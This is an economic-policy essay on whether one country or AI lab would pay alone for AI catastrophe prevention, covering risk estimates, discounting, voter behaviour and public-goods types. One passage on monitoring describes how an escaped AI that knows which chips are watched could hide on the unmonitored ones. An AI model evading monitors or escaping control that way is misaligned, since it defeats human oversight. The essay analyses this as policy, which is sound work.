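There are good reasons not to treat these limits as policy advice. The medical benefits are speculative, and both Jones' gamble and Bostrom's 97% leave out the option of waiting. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended Jones' model to include economic growth without advanced AI and pauses for safety work, and found that allowing for such growth weakens the case for accepting high risk. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculations, though many voters care about them at least a little, and he says the calculations don't support any particular policy. This has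 not satisfied critics such as Haggstrom, whose *full speed ahead* describes the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

A country that pauses alone might lose less than these figures suggest, because its people could still buy medicines that a rival's AI develops. But if the rival still has an AI that capable, the pause may not make the country much safer.

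## How low estimates of the risk shrink the stake

A government that puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a billion has no reason to spend $100 billion to prevent it, however much it values its citizens' lives. The argument that one actor would pay alone therefore also requires that actor to believe the risk is large enough to be worth acting on. Published estimates range from below 0.01% to 99.9%, so this premise can seem absurd or obvious depending on whose estimate the government uses.

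None of these estimates goes straight into Olson's test, though, because they measure the wrong thing.

### Total risk and removable risk

The total risk is the chance of an AI catastrophe, whoever builds the system. Some of it comes from the actor's own conduct, such as the models its companies train. The removable risk is how much the actor's effort would lower the total. Only the removable risk enters the test, as p × e in the expanded formula.

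Suppose the US government puts the total risk at 20% and blames American labs for 12 of those 20 points. A complete American pause would remove all 12 points only if the risk from abroad stayed at 8%. If foreign labs build much the same systems a few months later, that risk might rise to 19.9%, and the pause would have lowered the total by only 0.1 points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is still worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, but it isn't enough to justify a year's delay in Jones' example of halved mortality, which required a cut of more than half a point.

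An actor can also remove risk that it didn't create. A country without a frontier lab adds almost nothing to the total risk, but it could pay for safety research that American and Chinese labs then use.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, 1,321 of whom estimated how likely future AI was to wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A government that found all the respondents equally credible should use the mean rather than the median, because expected losses depend on the average probability.

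The wording of that question matters because it had no deadline and didn't assume that anyone would build superhuman AI. Another question in a 2023 survey did assume AI that outperforms people at every task, and 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

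The sample matters even more. The organizers of a Harvard event on the subject asked their audience nearly the same question and got a mean of 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). They attribute the difference partly to self-selection, since people who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical. Worried researchers may also be more willing to answer a survey about extinction, which would raise the 2023 figures.

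More than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), but someone could hold that view with a risk estimate of 1% or of 50%. Kauk also put the 2023 question to 241 AI models, whose median answer was 10%. That answer is hardly independent of the surveys of researchers, because the models probably picked up the published surveys in training, as Kauk points out.

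*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, has the most useful recent numbers. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if progress is slow and AI in 2030 is still just a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans. An official who gives the rapid scenario a 30% chance and the slow one 70% would put the overall risk at 4.4%.

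These figures probably overstate the chance of extinction, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest alive. They are closer to current opinion than the forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, co-written by Rose Hadshar, reports that the tournament's superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, while domain experts put it at 12%. It also notes that the tournament's forecasts of computing costs and of spending on the largest training run soon proved wrong.

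National risk registers usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. An AI catastrophe is hard to rank this way because even the International AI Safety Report, probably the closest thing to an official assessment, found too little evidence to say when or how people might lose control of AI.

The premise depends on what the potential payers believe, which may differ from any panel's estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Dario Amodei of Anthropic puts the risk at 10 to 25%. In September 2026 another leading figure at the company put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). President Trump, however, has dismissed such warnings. So the premise may hold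 for a lab but not for the government that regulates it.

### A very high risk that one country can't remove

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, shows how much total risk and removable risk can differ. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The project's forecasters recommend this delay but do not predict it. If the race continues instead, they do not expect humans to keep effective control.

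Suppose that judgment means a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, according to a summary of an interview with him by Rodriguez and Cox. On these numbers the plan cuts the risk by 60 percentage points, but it needs two governments. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, which limits how much time the United States could gain by slowing down alone. If slowing down alone lowered the risk only from 75% to 74%, it would achieve a sixtieth of what the plan would. That would still save 3.4 million American lives in expectation, so a government that believed these figures should act even without China.

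Greater pessimism doesn't always make the stake larger. Someone who puts the risk at 99.9% may think nobody can control superintelligence, in which case safety research would not reduce the risk and only stopping AI development would help.

Delay also leaves other dangers in place for longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that good AI might protect people from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so a long enough delay would eventually lose more safety than it gained, though it puts that point decades away. The expert forecasts suggest that the loss is small at first. With rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, which leaves about 5 percentage points for everything other than AI. Spread over the rest of the century, that is less than 0.1 points a year, and AI would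 prevent only part of it.

### How low is too low

The table shows what share of the total risk the $100 billion program would have to remove to reach its American break-even point of 1 in 34,000. It also shows what removing 1% of the risk would be worth to Americans.

| Estimate | Total risk | Share the $100 billion program must remove | Value of removing 1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (upper limit) | 0.01% | 29% | $3.4 billion |
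| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress, by 2100 | 2% | 0.15% | $680 billion |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 0.06% | $1.7 trillion |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, rapid progress, by 2100 | 10% | 0.03% | $3.4 trillion |
| Worked example from AI Futures Project | 75% | 0.004% | $25.5 trillion |

The table treats every estimate as a chance of extinction. If the catastrophes the experts had in mind killed only a tenth of Americans, the program would have to remove ten times as much of the risk, or 1.5% with slow progress and 0.3% with rapid progress. A well-run program still seems capable of either reduction.

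At LeCun's figure, the $100 billion program would have to remove 29% of the risk to break even, and it is hard to believe that any research effort would do that. If the total risk were below 1 in 34,000, the program would lose money even if it worked perfectly. But a cheaper measure could still be worthwhile, since someone who accepts 0.01% should be willing to spend up to $3.4 billion of American money to remove a hundredth of the risk. The sum worth paying falls in proportion to the total risk, so someone with a low estimate should usually support a smaller budget rather than no budget.

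China reaches its limit sooner as estimates of the risk fall. At the Sichuan value of a life, its break-even reduction is about 1 in 8,000, which is larger than LeCun's estimate of the entire risk. If the total risk is 2%, a $100 billion program would have to remove about 0.6% of that risk for China to break even.

Low estimates of the risk weaken the case for restraint much more than the case for research. If a year's pause has to lower the risk by half a percentage point, it can't be worthwhile when the total risk is below 0.5%. At 2%, the pause has to remove a quarter of the risk. This somewhat understates the case for a pause, because the experts' 2% assumes slow progress. An AI that is still only an assistant in 2030 is less likely to halve the death rate soon afterward, so fewer people would die because of a pause. Even so, an official who put the risk at 2% could reasonably fund the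 research and refuse to pause.

### The case for a very low figure

A skeptic can reach 0.01% by multiplying the probabilities of four steps. Someone has to build AI far more capable than people, the AI has to pursue harmful aims, it has to escape control, and people have to fail to stop it before it kills everyone. If each step has a 10% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 1 in 10,000. There are reasons to doubt each step. Roussel and colleagues, who favor a moratorium, concede that nobody is certain superintelligence is possible. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute panel expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

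The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each step has a 50% chance instead, the combined probability is about 6%, and nobody has the data to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

This uncertainty by itself keeps the expected loss high. Suppose an official is 90% confident in LeCun's 0.01% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the median researcher's 5% is right. The official's overall estimate should be

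0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.5%,

which is about fifty times LeCun's figure. The $100 billion program would then need to remove only about 0.6% of the risk. To get back down to 0.01%, the official would have to be almost certain that the researchers are wrong.

The weight on the higher figure needs some justification, since anyone can invent an alarming theory and ask for 10% confidence in it. The judgment of over a thousand AI researchers deserves some weight, even though few of them have a track record of forecasting catastrophes. Nearly all the program's expected benefit comes from the case in which they are right, so the official has to ask whether the program would work if AI really is that dangerous, since it might work less well in that case.

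The skeptics expect protective rules. If a forecaster's estimate is low because governments will probably step in, a government can't use that estimate as a reason to do nothing. For Olson's test, p should be the risk if the actor being tested makes no effort, which may be higher than the risk forecasters expect.

### Small probabilities and huge losses

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. If there is no limit on the loss people can claim, they can always claim one large enough to outweigh the small probability, and whoever tells the most frightening story ends up deciding the policy.

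This is a good objection to calculations that count trillions of future people. It has less force here because 2% or 10% is not a tiny probability, and because the loss can't exceed $3.4 quadrillion, the value of all American lives. With that limit, any danger with a total probability below 1 in 34,000 is excluded, however frightening it sounds.

The objection is harder to answer, however, when the removable risk is tiny, as it often is. Nobody could observe whether a program had lowered the risk of extinction by 1 in 34,000 or by 1 in 340,000, but the program would break even in the first case and lose $90 billion in the second. Highway officials work with individual risks just as small, but they can count deaths before and after they install a barrier.

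A partial remedy is to prefer safety measures that should also reduce smaller accidents. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute panel gives a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Preventing an event that would kill 50 Americans is worth only about $500 million by the standard measure, so preventing a few of them wouldn't repay the program. It would give officials some evidence about which methods work, though a safeguard that stops today's accidents could still fail against a much more capable system.

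## Discounting, elections and the neglect of small probabilities

A president could accept every number so far and still refuse to fund the $100 billion safety program. The $3.4 trillion gain to Americans is the value of a slightly lower chance of a disaster that might come after the president has left office, and nobody would be able to see that the risk had fallen. So a country or lab would pay alone only if its leaders also counted that gain when they decided.

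In the expanded version of Olson's test, the weight w measures how much of the danger a country's politics takes into account. The program's benefit is 34 times its cost, so the program passes as long as w is above 1/34, or about 3%. That threshold is low, but if the program cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, the gain would be $340 billion and w would have to be at least 29%.

### What a later benefit is worth today

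Governments count a future benefit as less than an immediate one. A benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of

B / (1 + r)^t,

where r is the discount rate. At 7%, $200 million a year from now counts as $187 million, and $200 million two years from now as $175 million. Agencies discount lives in the same way as money, so at 7% saving one person today counts as much as saving between seven and eight people in 30 years.

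American agencies take their discount rates from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and regulation. Its Circular A-4 covers the analysis of regulations. In November 2023 the Biden administration revised the circular and set a default rate of 2%, up from 1.7% in the draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

President Trump ordered OMB in 2025 to revoke that version and restore the one from 2003, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, by EDGI, a group that tracks changes to federal websites. The restored circular requires agencies to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, according to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*. The lower rate reflects how people trade consumption now against consumption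 later, and the higher one reflects returns on private investment. EDGI found that the Environmental Protection Agency was telling its staff to enter the higher rates by hand until it could update its software.

A research program is spending rather than regulation, so it falls under a companion document, Circular A-94. OMB's director, Russell Vought, reinstated its 1992 version in April 2025 with *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). That version's main discount rate is 7%.

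The table shows what the $3.4 trillion gain is worth today if the catastrophe it helps to prevent would otherwise come in five, ten or 30 years.

| Discount rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $3.1 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 3% | $2.9 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 7% | $2.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $450 billion |

Even at 7% over 30 years, the benefit is more than four times the cost. The cost would exceed the benefit only if the benefit were more than about 52 years away at a 7% rate, or about 178 years away at 2%. The table also slightly understates the benefit, because people will pay more for safety as they get richer. If the value of a statistical life grows by 1.5% a year, the $450 billion becomes roughly $700 billion.

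Discounting matters more when the case for the program is already weak. At 7% over 30 years, the program breaks even only if it lowers the risk by about 1 in 4,500. Someone who puts the total risk at 2% would need it to remove a little over 1% of that risk, compared with 0.15% without discounting. The same discounting would reduce China's gain from about $800 billion, at the Sichuan value of a life, to about $105 billion, which would barely cover the cost. At the lowest Beijing value, the benefit wouldn't cover the cost even if it were only five years away.

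Discounting can explain why governments neglect harms that are a century away. At 7%, a life saved in 100 years counts for a little over a thousandth of a life saved now. Discounting can't explain much of the neglect of AI risk if the danger is close. Even at the highest official rate, an official who expects the decisive moment in about five years should reduce the benefit by only 29%, which is small compared with the disagreements about how large the risk is.

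The official discount rates may not affect the decision much. Politicians probably think more about votes than about net present value. Congress would have to approve the $100 billion, and OMB circulars don't govern how its members vote. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes executive agencies under orders to repeal or trim rules that no statute requires, regardless of what a comparison of benefits and costs would show.

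### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence that voters don't reward disaster prevention comes from floods, storms and earthquakes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 for nearly all American counties with records of disaster damage and federal spending. They separated spending on relief after a disaster from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or always floods doesn't distort the result.

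When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote per $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total, after discounting at 4% and allowing for the protection to wear out. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, give a larger ratio of relief to preparedness spending, about 30 to 1, for 1985 to 2010.

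These figures give a crude estimate of w. If officials turn down projects that would return $15 for every dollar, they are giving the benefits a weight of less than 1/15, or about 7%. The true weight is probably higher, since officials tend to fund the best projects first and the next ones would return less than the average. Still, 7% is above the 3% that the AI program needs. If the benefits are also discounted at 7% a year over a ten-year wait, w falls to about 3.4% and the program barely passes. The weaker program, which needs 29%, would fail by a wide margin.

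Healy and Malhotra also examined whether voters ignored preparedness because the benefits arrive after the politician who paid for them has left office. Projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no more votes than the rest, and voters did not respond more to money spent just before an election. If the same is true of AI, an early date for the catastrophe won't make safety spending much more popular, even though it greatly reduces the effect of discounting.

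Relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, while collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, and the rest bought collective protection. AI safety research would be an extreme case, because it would pay a few thousand researchers and protect everyone else in a way they could not see.

### The evidence that voters do want prevention

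Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that Healy and Malhotra wrongly inferred people's preferences from election results. In 2021 they surveyed 2,932 American adults and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would do the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also favored prevention. A second survey in 2023, when Covid was less on people's minds, gave similar results.

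They also described a governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for either prevention or relief. Both choices gained support relative to refusing to spend more, but paying for prevention gained 3.3 times as much as paying for relief. The share of people who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

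Supporting a hypothetical governor commits no one to anything, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 11 general-election referendums since 1990 that state legislatures had referred to voters and that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums referred by legislatures. With only 11 cases, one fewer approval would have erased the difference, but the votes do at least show that people will sometimes pay for prevention when asked.

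Both sets of findings can be right. Survey respondents learned exactly what the governor had spent and why, whereas most voters never hear about a levee that held. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so legislators may not bother to publicize their spending on prevention. Short concludes in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that officials should feel "emboldened".

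Healy and Malhotra report one case that fits this explanation. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. The Democrats, who held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better between 1996 and 2000 in the participating counties than elsewhere. This is only weak evidence, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration canceled the program on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the program was credited with limiting the damage.

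Low visibility may not be the only problem. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would even punish one who spent more. The model depends on politicians knowing their own motives while voters can only guess at them.

Suppose some politicians build levees to protect people and others build them to enrich friends in the construction business. Voters see the spending but can't judge whether the levees were necessary. If the corrupt politicians are more eager to build, a big levee budget is a sign of corruption. An honest politician may then keep the budget small to avoid suspicion, which leaves everyone with less protection than they want.

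This worry seems at least as serious for AI, because few voters can tell useful safety research from safety-washing or a subsidy to a technology company. But survey evidence suggests that voters' suspicion is limited. When Gilens and colleagues offered the risk of corruption and waste as a reason to prefer relief, respondents rated it between a fair reason and a good one, below several other arguments.

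### Whether China's leaders look further ahead

China's leaders don't have to win elections, and the constitution has had no presidential term limits since 2018. Xi Jinping could reasonably expect to be in power when advanced AI arrives, and would face the consequences of neglecting it. The state can also keep up an expensive policy for years without asking voters, as it did with its strict Covid lockdowns.

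There is little evidence that this produces better preparation for rare disasters. Chinese officials below the top leadership want to be promoted, and promotion can reward short-term results as much as elections do. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, examined provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that faster economic growth made promotion more likely. An official judged on growth has little reason to slow a local AI company to guard against a danger that may never appear in the growth figures.

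Leaders without elections or a free press may also hear about danger too late. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, while the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1961 killed tens of millions. Healy and Malhotra cite a related finding that Indian politicians responded more vigorously to crises in places with more active media. Both examples concern harm that had already begun, so they are better evidence about relief than about prevention. They are still a reason not to assume that a long time in office leads to foresight.

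China's Covid policy did not show unusual patience either. China imposed its lockdowns after the virus had killed people in Wuhan, and gave them up within weeks after protests in late 2022. Its government seems more inclined to react strongly to a visible danger than to plan for an unprecedented one. It seems safer to give China roughly the same w as the United States, with wider uncertainty, than to assume that autocracy solves the problem.

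### Small probabilities and strong feelings

People often don't care ten times as much about a 1% risk as about a 0.1% risk, though the cost-benefit test assumes they do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" in a 2002 article of that name. When a bad outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on the outcome and largely ignore how likely it is.

Sunstein relied partly on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The typical answer was $1 if the chance was 1% and $18 if it was 99%, which is close to what the cost-benefit test predicts. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the typical answers were $7 and $10, so people offered only about 43% more when the probability was 99 times higher.

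In a similar test, Sunstein asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some faced a risk of 1 in a million and others 1 in 100,000, and some read a gruesome description of the disease. The average offer was higher for the tenfold higher risk, but far less than ten times as high, and the description also raised it.

A voter who thinks this way won't much care whether a safety program reduces risk enough to justify its cost or by only a tenth of that amount. Politicians who follow such voters could fund either kind of program, or neither.

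People may treat a small probability as zero when the danger arouses no feeling. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, sold people insurance against a 1% chance of losing real money. Some offered nothing, others offered well above the expected loss, and few offered anything in between. So w may be near zero for some people and above one for others, and an average would describe hardly anyone.

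Jonathan Wiener, another legal scholar, argues in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that societies neglect the rarest and worst disasters for reasons that don't apply to familiar ones, so extinction might be among the ignored dangers. People judge danger by examples that come easily to mind, and nobody can remember an extinction. They also become numb to very large numbers of deaths, and may care less about billions of victims than about one child they can picture. The threat of liability can't make anyone careful either, because no courts would be left to impose it.

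The same reasoning applies to elections. A president who neglects the levees may lose votes after a flood, but no voters would be left to punish a president who failed to prevent human extinction. Governments also often learn to prevent a kind of disaster by suffering one first, which they could not do with extinction.

Disagreement about the risk could also lower demand for prevention. In the model in *Preventing Controversial Catastrophes*, demand for public action falls by as much as 40% when groups disagree about how likely an economic disaster is, and costly policies may win enough support only after a disaster. Most of the fall comes from people buying private insurance instead. Private insurance is useless after extinction, so that part of the effect should largely disappear for AI. Even a 40% fall would leave w at 60%, far above what the program needs.

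### When a vivid accident changes the politics

A smaller AI disaster could provide the memorable example that extinction can't. Hurricane Katrina did this for flood control. Experts had warned about the levees in California's Central Valley before the storm, but large-scale action came only afterward, as Healy and Malhotra recount. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. Most voters in Los Angeles and Orange counties supported it, though their counties would get little direct protection.

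Concern about flood protection faded quickly even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters put hurricane protection and levees first. The survey questions differed slightly, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. An AI accident might therefore give politicians a year or two to pass a large program, and the program would need funding that continued after people lost interest.

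Vivid accidents can also lead to too much protection, or the wrong kind. Healy and Malhotra suspect that spending on airline security after September 11, 2001 was excessive. After an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, voters might demand better hospital security and still ignore the risk of losing control of AI. They might also demand a broad ban that gives up medical benefits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Probability neglect can push w above one, and the country would then overspend.

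### What American voters now think about AI

The American public already worries about AI, even though nothing like extinction has happened. AP-NORC found in a poll published in October 2026 that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, think AI is developing too fast, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, reported in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

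These numbers suggest that people can take an unprecedented danger seriously. They also make it seem less likely that a politician would lose an election for acting on AI risk. If legislators underestimate support for AI safety as they underestimate support for disaster prevention, some may be missing a chance to win votes.

But neither question includes a cost or a choice between AI safety and, say, cheaper health care. Someone can be very concerned about AI and still vote based on grocery prices. Some of those who want slower development may be thinking mainly about jobs or electricity bills, and those concerns wouldn't give them a reason to support research on controlling superhuman systems.

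If elections do push toward action, they may favor restraint over research. Voters who think AI is moving too fast can see whether a politician has tried to slow it down, but they would hardly notice a grant for alignment research. The cost-benefit test tends to favor research, because a year's pause has to remove far more of the risk than the research program does to be worthwhile. An American government could therefore respond to public concern and still not fund the program it has the best reason to fund alone.

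## Which parts of AI safety one actor can supply alone

If American politicians were willing to pay for both a research program and a pause, the share of the risk that each removed (e in the expanded version of Olson's test) would depend on how the American effort combined with everyone else's.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods depend on only the largest or the smallest contribution.

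Suppose three countries put 10, 4 and 1 units of effort into protection. If the efforts add up, everyone gets 15 units. If only the largest effort counts, everyone gets 10, and protection is a best-shot good, like a cure that one laboratory discovers for the whole world. If only the smallest counts, everyone gets 1, and protection is a weakest-link good, like a sea wall around an island, where the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

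If the first country adds another 5 units, the sum rises to 20 and the best shot to 15, but the weakest link stays at 1. So a lone payer can supply a best-shot good and can usually add to a sum, but it can't improve a weakest-link good unless it is the weakest link.

When everyone in a group could contribute, the order is reversed. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary underprovision is worse for best-shot goods than for sums, and much milder for weakest-link goods. With a weakest-link good like the sea wall, someone who skimps on their stretch floods their own house too, so they can't free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with players who contributed one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

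The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to countries in the 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* According to a review by Anomaly (2009), Barrett placed global public goods on a spectrum by how many countries must cooperate to supply them. One country can build a satellite navigation system that everyone uses. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part, because the disease can spread again from the last place that has it. Slowing climate change falls in between, since it requires the large emitters but not small countries such as Monaco.

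Barrett also observed that failed states can be the weak links, which gives other countries a reason to help them. One actor can therefore sometimes supply a weakest-link good by paying for another's contribution.

Blomquist and colleagues apply the same categories to AI safety. They treat breakthroughs in verification and robustness as best shots, shared standards for assessing AI as a sum, and basic safety and monitoring in every country as weakest links. This is a useful start, but it doesn't settle which category restraint belongs in, and monitoring is harder to classify than it looks.

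### Alignment methods

If a lab discovers how to make very capable AI reliably do what people intend, and publishes the method, a second lab that discovers the same method adds nothing. Alignment research is therefore close to a best-shot good. It is also the most promising kind of safety work for one actor to fund alone, because the United States could pay for the discovery and every developer in the world could use it.

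Nobody knows which approach will work, so several attempts are better than one, but a single rich enough actor could fund them all. If five teams each have an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%.

The bigger difficulty is getting rivals to adopt a safety method. Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. A method that halves a developer's risk lowers the total to 14.5% if only its inventor uses it and to 9.75% if both do, so slightly more than half of the benefit depends on the rival adopting it.

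A rival would probably adopt a safety method that cost nothing. The best-shot label fits worst when a method works but makes AI much slower or more expensive to run. A careful lab might accept this, but one struggling to catch up might not. The world would then be only as safe as the lab that refused, which would make safety a weakest-link good even though one actor had paid for the whole discovery. That actor could still offer to cover the rival's extra costs, much as a rich country might help a failed state.

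A safety method that also makes AI more useful would spread easily, but it could make dangerous systems arrive sooner. Blomquist and colleagues add that the major AI powers may refuse to share safety advances they regard as strategic advantages. They suggest that a technically advanced country outside the rivalry could share such advances instead, but the countries with the best AI are currently the rivals. If the actor that paid for a method keeps it secret, only that actor's own systems become safer.

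### Defenses and monitoring

Defenses limit the damage a dangerous AI can do once somebody has built it. They include more secure power grids, early detection of new pathogens, and checks on what data centers are running. Each actor's efforts mostly add to the total protection. If the United States secures its hospitals' computer networks, those networks are harder to attack even if French hospitals do nothing.

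A country can do much to protect itself from AI threats without anyone else's cooperation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats. This strategy doesn't require the United States to win the AGI race or slow anyone else down. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends a broader program that includes protecting infrastructure, making cybersecurity far better and practicing how to run essential services when systems fail.

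The payer also keeps a large part of the benefit. In a July 2026 publication, the think tank RAND argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could help a firm or country that loses the race to advanced AI pull ahead afterward. This private benefit makes a lone payer more likely to act, but it also makes these defenses less of a public good, since a secure American power grid, for example, does little for Paraguay.

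Calling monitoring a sum is wrong if an escaped AI can look for unmonitored chips. By Epoch AI's count, about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States. Suppose the US government could detect an escaped AI on any of those chips, but nobody was watching the rest. If the AI copied itself to chips at random, monitoring would catch it about 72% of the time. If it knew which chips were monitored, it would go to the other 28% and nobody would catch it. Blomquist and colleagues therefore have a point when they call monitoring a weakest link.

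But the American effort would still help somewhat, because it would confine the AI to about a quarter of the chips and perhaps give people more time to respond. Monitoring seems closest to a sum against accidents and clumsy systems, but closest to a weakest link against an AI that is good at hiding, which is the kind more likely to cause an extinction.

### Restraint

Restraint is the hardest part of AI safety for one actor to supply alone. If several developers can build an AI that escapes control, only one of them has to go ahead for that to happen. The others could all stop without making that developer any more careful.

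*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this to its limit, with a model of a race in which a player who waits does nothing to reduce the chance of global catastrophe. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. Let V be the prize for a successful first strike, π the chance of success, D the damage from a failed one, and I the direct cost of attacking. The attacker breaks even when

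V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π.

If π is 10%, D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 910 to justify the attack. If D doubles to 200, the prize has to be worth 1,810. More destructive weapons make each side more cautious because waiting keeps it alive. The model of the AI race assumes that the player faces the same catastrophe whether it waits or not, so a worse catastrophe gives it no extra reason to wait. If that assumption were right, extinction stakes would not produce restraint.

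A country with a clear lead in AI can probably supply some restraint alone. If every American lab pauses, the most capable AI in the world stays at roughly the same level until China catches up.

Restraint can also help after the rival has caught up, because two dangerous projects give the world two chances of an accident.

### Two developers

Let a be the chance that one developer causes a catastrophe and b the chance that its rival does. If the two are independent, the total risk is

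1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b).

If the first developer reduces its own risk to zero, the total risk falls by a × (1 − b), the chance that its system would have killed everyone and the rival's would not. The table assumes that the first developer's risk starts at 10%.

| Rival's risk | Total risk if both go ahead | Total if the first developer reaches zero | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10 points |
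| 10% | 19% | 10% | 9 points |
| 50% | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| 90% | 91% | 90% | 1 point |

The first developer makes the same sacrifice in every row. If a rival's AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the first developer gets only about half the benefit, because in half of the cases where its own AI would have caused a catastrophe, the rival's would have caused one anyway.

Even so, a reduction of 5 percentage points would save 17 million American lives in expectation, as many as AI would save in ten years in Jones' example of halved mortality. On those numbers, the United States should accept a delay of up to ten years to make its own AI perfectly safe. A more reckless rival makes restraint less worthwhile, but restraint is pointless only if the rival is extremely reckless. The United States should accept a delay of up to 18 years if the rival's AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction,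 and up to two years if that chance is 90%.

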